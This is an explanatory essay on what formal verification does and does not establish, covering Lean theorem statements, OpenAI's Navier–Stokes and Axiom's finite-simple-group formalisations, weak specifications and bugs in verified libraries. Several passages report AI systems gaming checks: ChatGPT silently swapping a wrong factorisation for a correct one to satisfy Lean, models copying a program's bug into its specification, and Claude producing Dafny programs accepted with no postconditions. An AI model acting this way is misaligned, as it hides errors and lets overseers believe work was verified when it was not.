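A score near 100% is strong evidence that a system can prove true statements of the same size and kind as those in the benchmark, given a similar budget. The budget can greatly affect the score. The vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and its reported success rate for Lean was only 27% when it came out in 2025. In Yao's experiment, GPT-5.4 reached 95% on a subset of these Lean problems, using up to 50 model calls per problem. It had solved only 60.3% after ten calls, and it solved 24.6% without reasoning or tools. On the hardest part of the subset, which concerns arithmetic with very large numbers, it had solved 20 of 62 problems after 20 calls and 42 after 30, so an evaluation that stopped at 20 calls would have badly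 underestimated it.

A model can score low for reasons other than weak mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% on ProofBench even though nearly every proof it submitted was correct. According to Vals AI, it usually reached the 40-turn limit without submitting anything.

A high score also shows little about whether people could work with the result. The AI formalization leaderboard run by Lean contains far harder mathematics than PutnamBench, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. Axiom Math's prover had solved 264 of the leaderboard's problems by November 2026. Solutions only have to be correct, and Lean states in its introduction that the leaderboard does not measure whether the code is readable or reusable. Vero has no concurrent programs, and Ye and colleagues leave the maintenance of verified code to future work.

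Most of these benchmarks also supply the specification, which most software lacks. SWE-Proof is the most relevant test here for such software, and about half of Opus 4.8's specifications failed the benchmark's audit.

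## Does the formal theorem say what the mathematician meant?

Lean can only check a theorem in the form in which someone has written it. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard gave an example on the Xena blog, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In slightly adapted form, it reads:

```
def fermat_last_theorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. The definition compiles. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides of the equation are 0, so the statement is false. The correct version rules out zero:

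```
def fermat_last_theorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author would soon find out why. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author had written ∃ ("there exist") instead of ∀ ("for all"), the theorem would only claim that some numbers fail to satisfy Fermat's equation. Since 1³ + 1³ is 2, not 1³, Lean would accept a very short proof of this claim under the name `fermat_last_theorem`.

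### Statements that need thousands of lines

Anyone who knows a little Lean can check the corrected version in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers and powers. The formal statements of some much deeper theorems are almost as easy to read. Leech and colleagues point out that the statement of OpenAI's result on the zeros of the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error.

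Statements become hard to read when they use concepts that Mathlib lacks, because the author has to define those concepts and a reader has to check the definitions too. The Hodge conjecture is an extreme case. It predicts, roughly, which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. A proposed Lean version, written for a collection of conjectures run by Google DeepMind, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathlib has no definition, for example, of the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each of the smaller shapes.

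Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a list with these entries:

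- the cyclic groups of prime order
- the alternating groups on at least five symbols
- sixteen infinite families known as groups of Lie type
- 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements and is called the Monster

A formal statement has to define every entry. Its Lean file imports more than 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. These lines belong to Tau Ceti, a library in which, according to *TauCeti*, AI systems write and review the code while people set the roadmap and report problems. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

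### What a proof reveals about the definitions

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If the definition of the Monster mistakenly described a different group, the real Monster would still be a finite simple group, but it would be missing from the list. The formal theorem would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. The same argument applies to every entry on the list, so the proof tests the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups.

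A proof that every finite simple group is on the list does not rule out extra entries. If the definition of one family were loose enough to include some groups that aren't simple, the theorem would still hold. In the worst case, a definition would include every finite group and the theorem would be trivial. That seems very unlikely here, because Axiom's agents wrote 43.1 million lines and would almost certainly have found a one-line proof if there were one, but a few wrong entries could go unnoticed.

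Other theorems about the same groups can help check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups from codes, lattices and similar objects, and proves that each is simple and how many elements it has. A proof that Tau Ceti's versions are the same groups would rule out spurious entries among those 15.

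A statement without a proof has none of this support. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) describes an earlier Lean version of the classification, written by people, with an axiom replacing the omitted proofs. That version defined most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the equations they satisfy. One wrong equation can reduce such a group to a single element, and there was no attempted proof of the classification to expose such a mistake.

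The Hodge conjecture is in the same position, because nobody has proved it. Authors can still test the definitions by proving simpler facts that ought to follow from them. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers noted that some definitions need more of these supporting lemmas to show that they are correct. For the cycle class map, one could compute its value on a few familiar shapes and check the answers against textbooks. If a model ever proves the formal version of the Hodge conjecture, people will have to check those 10,000 lines very carefully before accepting the result as a proof of the conjecture itself.

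### How much of OpenAI's release does Lean cover?

Sometimes the intended theorem is not in the Lean code at all. Buzzard looked at the theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and found that for about 13% of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Several different counts of this release are in circulation:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 722 | Papers in the release |
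| 372 | Open problems that the papers address |
| About 45% of 722 (roughly 325) | Papers that came with some Lean code |
| 290 | Theorems that came with Lean code |
| About 38 of the 290 | Theorems whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem |

One of the 38 is Lech's multiplicity conjecture in commutative algebra, which had been open since 1960. OpenAI's paper proves it in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which falls short of the full conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but anyone who wants to rely on the full conjecture still has to read the written proof.

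OpenAI announced that it was sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and would add more later. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the work was unfinished.

In October, Leech and colleagues had reported that 42% of the problems, apparently meaning all 372, came with a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156. Buzzard's figures from a month later do not conflict with this, because they count theorems even when the Lean code does not cover the whole result.

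For the remaining 252 or so theorems, the Lean code does state a main theorem, but someone still has to compare it with the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched. By mid-November many of the papers still lacked this check, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

### Three claims about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2026 OpenAI's internal model proved that their solutions can break down in finite time, and the company published a written paper together with a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". There are three different things this could mean:

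1. The formal theorem is true.
2. The formal theorem matches the theorem that people wanted.
3. The argument in the written paper is correct.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal theorem, unless the kernel has a flaw. The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant or what the paper says.

The formal theorem matches the official wording of one of the outcomes that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, when it offered a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, the theorem covers fluids of every positive viscosity. For each, there is a smooth initial flow and a smooth outside force such that no smooth solution lasts forever (or, in unbounded space, no such solution with bounded energy).

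Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". The loophole is presumably that the official wording allows an outside force to act on the fluid, which makes the result less interesting than a breakdown without one. If so, translating the problem into Lean more carefully would not settle the dispute, which is over what the original problem should have been.

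### Where the written and formal proofs differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) addresses the third claim. It distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation, meaning machine translation of mathematics into a proof assistant's language. The first is to obtain a formal proof of a theorem whose statement is already correct in Lean, using a written proof as a guide. This task succeeds when Lean accepts any proof without `sorry` or extra axioms. The second is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions, intermediate results and, if the aim is to validate the text, its arguments.

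If Lean accepts a model's formal version of a written proof, that is little evidence that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result will repair errors along the way, and when the written argument is wrong, it has to find a different one.

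They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found two mismatches. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation for a periodic function in two dimensions. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of the input F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The written proof goes roughly like this:

1. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 derivatives under control, the waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
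2. Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|). This uses up one of the powers.
3. Taking m derivatives of the solution uses up m more, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3.
4. The sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite, so the solution's derivatives are bounded.

The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs one more derivative. In two dimensions any exponent above 2 gives a finite sum, so the written estimate appears to be right, although Lean has not checked it. The weaker version does not affect the main theorem, because the functions in the lemma are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order.

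The second mismatch is larger. In proving that two solutions with the same data must be equal, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure. Its bound (10.19) depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The corresponding Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and it does not imply the paper's bound. The arguments also differ, because the paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler case of that theorem and compensates with an extra derivative.

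Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They object that the Lean code is not a reason to trust the paper's intermediate steps. This is a fair point, and it matters to anyone who wants to use bound (10.19) in another paper, though much less to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down. OpenAI described the repository as formalising the "results" in its papers, which could reasonably mean only the main theorems.

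A model can also help find such mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each passage, it identified the discrepancy in just over three minutes. They still had to check both proofs by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

### A true theorem with a faulty proof

The Unbalanced Group Theorem is one of the main steps in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found the error while following the original papers and reached the same result by a different route.

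This was one of 34 noteworthy places where Axiom had to depart from the published record, besides many typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. If Axiom had wanted only an accepted proof of the final theorem, its agents might have replaced the faulty argument without telling anyone, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial. Group theorists learned about the fault because Axiom recorded where its proof departed from the papers and published an account of the problem.

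### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. They imagine a textbook whose author lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in n and at least nine other variables. The author picks one and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

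The remark is elementary algebra if r exists. But some polynomials give equations that can be solved for every n. A simpler example, with only two other variables, is x + y − n = 0, which always has the solution x = n, y = 0. In such cases N and r don't exist, so the remark has no faithful translation. A model can still write a translation that Lean accepts, because Mathlib's `sInf`, which gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 for the empty set. N is then 0 and r is 1, so the remark becomes 4 = 4.

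A careful translator would therefore have to find out whether N exists. No program can do this for every polynomial on the list. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input, and no program can solve even that in general. Bastounis and colleagues construct further versions that are harder still, without limit.

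The theorem rules out a translator that always gives the right verdict, but not one that is never wrong and sometimes unable to answer. Mathlib has another command for the same purpose, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists. A translation that used it would not compile until someone supplied that proof, which a good referee would also ask of the textbook's author. The theorem also applies to any human translator who follows a fixed procedure. In practice, mathematicians avoid the problem by proving that an object exists before they use it, much as programmers can show that a particular program stops even though no general method works for every program.

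### How often do translations go wrong?

A worst-case theorem gives no error rate, so it is more useful to look at how people and models translate real mathematics. The clearest failure is Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks. Meta announced 45,000 verified Lean declarations, and counted 56% of the target statements in one of the books as formalised. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that in the algebraic geometry folder the project had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Neither complaint involved an undecidable definition. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other models.

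People also write formal statements that don't match the intended mathematics. Logical Intelligence's prover found 28 of these among the 672 statements that people had written for PutnamBench. Such mistakes are probably more common in statements about more advanced mathematics, because those statements use more definitions that few people have read.

Newer projects make the comparison easier. Axiom's Lean version of the Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry textbook of about 7,500 pages, has some 16 million lines. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a permanent tag links every Lean declaration to the passage it comes from, so a mathematician who wants to use one lemma can check just that lemma and the definitions behind it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows written and formal statements side by side, with a warning that people still need to verify that they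 match. Proof-checking software can't do this for them, because it only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given.

More people do this checking for a famous theorem than for an obscure one. In the discussion that Rute started, Elliot Glazer thought Lean users had by then thoroughly scrutinised Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow thought an obscure lemma in a preprint would be much harder to check, even with an honest and cooperative author, because an average referee would struggle to establish that the Lean version is the same lemma.

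## Why can formally verified software still have bugs?

A program's specification can differ from what its users want, just as a formal theorem can differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. The proof then shows only that the program meets the wrong specification. Software also has a problem that pure mathematics does not, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the program, while users run compiled code on a physical computer, usually alongside unverified code.

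### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the task is to sort a list of integers in ascending order. An obvious specification is that no number in the result is larger than a number after it. Dafny accepts the following program:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line, or postcondition, compares every pair of positions i and j in the result where i comes before j. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no pairs to compare, so the postcondition holds.

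To repair the specification, its author has to require that the result contains the same numbers as the input:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each number occurs but not the order. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the result must now contain one 1, one 2 and one 3, and the only ascending arrangement is 1, 2, 3. Dafny rejects the program that returns an empty list. The exact wording matters because comparing ordinary sets would let a program turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, and requiring only that every input number appears in the result would let it turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 10.

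The repaired version still doesn't limit how long the program may take. A program that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one would pass, even though 20 numbers can be ordered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways.

Experts also miss gaps in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but an empty result meets both conditions. Changing one symbol, from "implies" to "if and only if", added the missing requirement that the result contain every shared element.

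### Weak and vacuous specifications

The first sorting specification is weak because it rules out some wrong results, such as 3, 1, 2, but allows others. A vacuous specification rules out nothing, so every program meets it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Yueyang Feng and Sergey, 2026) gives the two simplest forms. In one, the postcondition is always true. In the other, the precondition, or requirement on the input, is never true, so no input could make the program violate the specification.

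Programmers can accidentally write requirements that contradict each other, which has the same effect as writing "false" as a precondition. If a function requires x to be above 10 and below 5, a verifier will accept any code for it. Formal mathematics has the same problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project in which a model formalised a result about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that appear in optics. A check that translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language rated it faithful, but a later review found that two of its hypotheses contradicted each other, so the theorem applied to nothing. The project now tests for this automatically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and running the same proof again. If the proof still works, the hypotheses are most likely contradictory.

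*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuous" to a 2001 paper on model checkers, tools that explore every state a system can reach. In that paper, Beer and colleagues pointed out that a property can pass because the situation it describes never arises. For example, "every request gets a reply" is true of a system that never receives a request.

Weak specifications seem to be far more common than vacuous ones. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny. The specification was weaker than the reference in 60 cases, failed Dafny's verification in 51, and was trivial in only four. A search for empty or always-true conditions would have missed nearly all the weak specifications.

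A model can also copy a program's mistake into the specification. If a sorting program drops repeated numbers and a model reads the code before writing the specification, the specification may require only that the output contain the same set of numbers as the input, ignoring repeats. The proof then succeeds because the program and the specification contain the same error. A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong, so *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) does not always count a successful verification as a success.

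### Programs with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little a "verified" label can mean. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The verifier rejects the program.
- The verifier accepts it, but what it proved has no link to the specification.
- The proof does use the specification, but the specification does not capture what the user asked for.

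Many studies report only how often the verifier accepts, which covers just the first of these.

For their main experiment, they reproduced a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny, and once Dafny has accepted it, a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 1,447 short problems from three benchmarks:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
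|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked that they would finish and would not read outside an array, but it proved nothing general about their answers. Most of the HumanEval programs were right anyway, and 92.6% of attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but verification contributed very little to that.

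The contrast between 99.1% and 1.9% comes from only one model and one style of prompt. The prompt's example program, taken from the 2025 method, has test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes these test cases pass and leaves them to be checked when the program runs. Claude may have copied the example. Vempaty and colleagues consider this plausible but did not isolate the effect of the prompt.

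The last row of the table also undercounts useful specifications. It includes only postconditions that mention a function or condition defined in the separate specification. The postcondition `y == 2 * x` would be left out, even though it completely describes the doubling function. A postcondition that mentions a condition named `Correct` from that specification would be counted, even if the condition is always true. The middle row is a better guide to how many programs had something to prove.

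A second experiment gives more reason for concern, because its results do not depend on missing postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues built VCG, a system that rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. With the same model, VCG wrote Rust programs for two other benchmarks. Of the programs it fully verified, 124 of 1,080 on one benchmark (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 on the other (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests.

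They also examined the specifications of 1,316 programs from the second benchmark that were verified and had passed the tests. One check runs the postcondition as a program on right and wrong answers to see whether it can distinguish them. Only 535 specifications (41%) passed this and the benchmark's related checks. So even when the code worked, the specification was often inadequate, and a later change to the code could have introduced a bug without breaking the proof.

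### One way of using a library

A specification may describe one use of a program perfectly and omit the others. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, raise this problem with the proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries. The specifications were existing fuzz tests, and a fuzz test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order.

Formally verified software can still have a bug if the proof covers only a test that never triggers it. For example, a made-up library opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount that remains. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. On the first read the total and the remainder are the same, so the test never fails, and the proof shows this for every input up to 64 MB. But if a program has 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes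 twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and continues to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues have agents write a test program that treats its input as a list of library calls to make. The program skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading data that is already closed, because those errors are the caller's fault. A proof that this test program never crashes covers every program that uses the library properly.

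Lim and colleagues have released such test programs for 29 libraries as a challenge for other researchers. The proofs are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length and data that persists between calls. The agents also had to work out each library's rules from its code and documentation. Lim and colleagues checked the results by hand, but if a rule is too strict, the proof will again miss some legitimate uses.

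### Testing a specification

A specification is much shorter than the proof, so the traditional safeguard is to read the specification carefully. Researchers now also test specifications, much as programmers test code. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) uses small examples such as sorting 3, 1, 2. The verifier has to prove that the result is 1, 2, 3 using only the sorting function's specification. This is impossible with the weak specification above, which would also allow an empty list.

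Agents wrote tests like this for 52 verified algorithms from a standard textbook, and the tests exposed gaps in eight specifications. One was for a hash table, a structure for storing and finding data quickly. Its insert function reports failure when the table is full, but the specification did not define when failure was allowed, so a function that always reported failure and stored nothing would have passed verification.

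Another gap concerned Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links every point in a network. The test used a triangle whose sides have weights 1, 2 and 3, so the right answer has a total weight of 3. The verifier could not prove this, because the postcondition covered only the sizes of some arrays and a few of their values. It did not require the connections to link all the points or to have the lowest total weight. Agents repaired the specification and the proof over several rounds.

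Proofs of this sort are slow in Lean, so Feng and Sergey test specifications without proving anything. They take an input with a known correct answer, change the answer slightly, and check whether the specification still accepts it. For example, sorting an empty list should give an empty list. If the specification also accepts a list containing 0, it is too weak. Small changes work better than random answers because wrong answers tend to resemble correct ones.

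Researchers tested 292 specifications from the benchmarks VERINA and CLEVER and found that 31, about one in ten, were too weak to rule out wrong results. One described a function that returns the last position of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. The specification had conditions for −1 and for results of 0 or more, but none for other negative numbers, so it always accepted −2. For an empty array and the value 0, it also accepted position 0, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program looks up a position that does not exist. The benchmarks' developers acknowledged the problems, and VERINA's team had fixed nearly all of theirs by May.

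Someone can test a specification by deliberately breaking a correct program, for example by making it return an empty list, and asking the verifier to prove that the broken program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. If it fails, the specification may still be too weak, because the verifier can miss a proof that exists.

All these tests can miss errors that nobody thought to include. Lahiri points out that the deliberate mistakes should resemble those that people and models make. Tests that look for a single correct answer do not suit tasks with several, such as finding any one of the shortest routes between two towns. If the same agent writes both the tests and the specification, the specification could cover only the tested cases, such as lists of three numbers. Swamy and Lahiri have not seen this happen, but they suggest hiding the tests from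 the agent that writes the specification.

### Asking the user

Only the user can settle some questions about what a program should do. Someone who asks for a function that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. Each behavior has a valid specification, and no test can show which one the person meant unless somebody already knows the expected answer.

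Lahiri uses the term "intent formalisation" for turning informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. These range from a few test cases to a full formal description of what the program should do. TiCoder, a system that uses test cases, has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different results, and prompts the user to judge whether a particular result is right. One answer can rule out many candidates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged whether AI-written code was right rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

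That study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method produces questions only about points on which the candidates differ, so if they all misunderstand the request in the same way, the user is never asked about it. This could well happen, since *FCP* (2026) found that different models tend to make the same errors when they formalise requests. For the same reason, a second model's review of a specification is a weaker check than it sounds. Users can also approve a wrong result without noticing the error, or may not have decided yet what they want.

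### What a bug hunt found in lean-zip

Even with a perfect specification, the proof covers only part of what runs on a computer. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which tested the program on nearly 106 million inputs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside that code.

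The first bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the code used this number without checking it. Given a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), it tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file.

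The other bug was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it also stores information about the data. Computers usually hold such numbers in 64 bits, so if n is the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. This flaw affected every version of Lean at the time, and a fix was soon under review.

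Lean did not accept a false proof, although the post's title suggests it did. The runtime is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, and the theorem about compression is still true. But that distinction does not help someone whose program crashes when they open a harmful ZIP file. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) stated that an AI had "proved the code correct", but the theorem printed underneath covers compression and decompression, not the archive reader.

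### Compilers, timing and hardware

Gopinathan compares this result with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers. They found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisation stages. Most verified programs go through unverified compilers. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, if a compiler silently produces wrong code, neither a proof about the source code nor a human review of it will reveal the problem. Verification tools can also have bugs, and researchers who tested one, Frama-C, with randomly generated C code found 50.

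A compiler can also break a security property without making the program's output wrong. Cryptographic code should take the same time to run whatever the secret key is, because an attacker who can measure small timing differences may be able to work out the key. Programmers write the code to do this, but an optimising compiler may add a shortcut that only some keys trigger. Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the security company Cryspen tries to prevent this through careful coding, but does not prove that its compiled code is safe from such attacks.

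Verified software can still leak secrets through the processor it runs on. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit how processors guess which instructions come next and start them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the work leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can detect. A formal model that describes only the final result of each instruction leaves out these traces, so a proof based on it does not rule out the attacks.

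A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the software. An insulin pump could be proved to always deliver the dose its formula prescribes and still harm a patient if the glucose sensor gives a false reading.

### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library that Cryspen writes in Rust and partly verifies. It includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that should resist quantum computers. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that the same starting data produced different keys and signatures on two kinds of computer. The cause was a piece of substitute code for processors that lack certain instructions, and nobody had verified it.

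The security firm Symbolic Software then looked for more problems in Cryspen's libraries. Its *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (February 2026) reported four flaws and accused Cryspen of using "formally verified" as a marketing term. One flaw was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages. Each message needs a different number, called a nonce, which the library derived from a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and the library would reuse old nonces, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. The code did check for overflow, but it compared the counter with a number too large for 32 bits to hold, so the check could never detect an overflow.

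Symbolic Software argued that formal verification is not designed to catch bugs like these, but that seems wrong for the counter bug. Verus, for instance, rejects an addition unless it can prove that the result fits, as it did with the doubling function. That bug was missed because nobody had applied such a tool to this code.

Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company on 12 February. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that libcrux was still a pre-release library with its verified parts documented. The bugs in libcrux had been in unverified code, including the substitute code, which Bhargavan had written. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", he wrote. He also announced clearer documentation but did not mention the nonce problem.

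On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) reported three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. One concerns rounding. ML-KEM shortens numbers from 0 to 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computer division normally rounds down, so programs usually add half the divisor first. When d is 4, the divisor is 16 and the right amount to add is 8. The specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for shortening, where the divisor is 3,329, so zero expands to 1,664 / 16 = 104 instead of 0.

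Symbolic Software claimed that the specification gave the wrong result for every input. That is slightly overstated, because zero still expands to zero when d is 11. The other two mistakes were a missing conversion step in the encryption specification and a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

The Rust code did the rounding and the conversion correctly, so it did not match its specification, and a proof that it matched should have failed. The verifier did not catch the mismatch because Cryspen's build settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. This was partly for speed, as the build skipped a list of slow modules by default, including the one with the false lemma. Cryspen's status page listed that module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again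 before the company accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automatic run that included the slow modules.

These three mistakes did not make libcrux compute wrong answers, and checking the proofs would have exposed them, so they are evidence more against Cryspen's description of its library than against formal verification. The bugs that harmed users were in unverified code. *Verification Theatre*, Symbolic Software's paper on the case, reports that one of these bugs caused real decryption failures in Signal (Kobeissi, 2026).

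The paper, last revised in June, counts 13 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. (Symbolic Software's 2026 *The Verification Facade* counts 16 across six projects.) Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The two companies differed in how well they documented what the proofs cover and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

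### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988, in an article called "Program Verification: The Very Idea", that no proof could ever close this second gap. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises.
2. For an abstract machine, the premises are definitions. If "add" means mathematical addition, a program that adds 2 and 2 on this machine must produce 4.
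3. For a physical computer, the proof needs a further premise, that the computer behaves as the definitions prescribe.
4. This premise is a claim about the world. Tests can support it, but a chip may have a design fault or break tomorrow.
5. A proof can therefore establish what a program does on an abstract machine, but never guarantee what a physical computer will do.

Formally verified software can still have bugs because a proof covers a model of the software, and the model may not match what actually runs. Arithmetic has the same limitation. 50 + 50 is always 100, but 50 ml of alcohol mixed with 50 ml of water makes only about 96 ml. Symbolic Software made a similar argument about libcrux. It described verification as covering a model of the Rust code, "plus hope that LLVM generates correct code" and that everything beneath the LLVM compiler works as documented.

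Defenders of verification usually accept Fetzer's conclusion but deny that it makes verification pointless. Engineers use a model of steel to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and the calculation is useful even though a particular beam may have a hidden crack. Likewise, a proof can show that if the compiler and the hardware work as described, the program meets its specification. Anyone looking for bugs can then concentrate on the specification and those assumptions.

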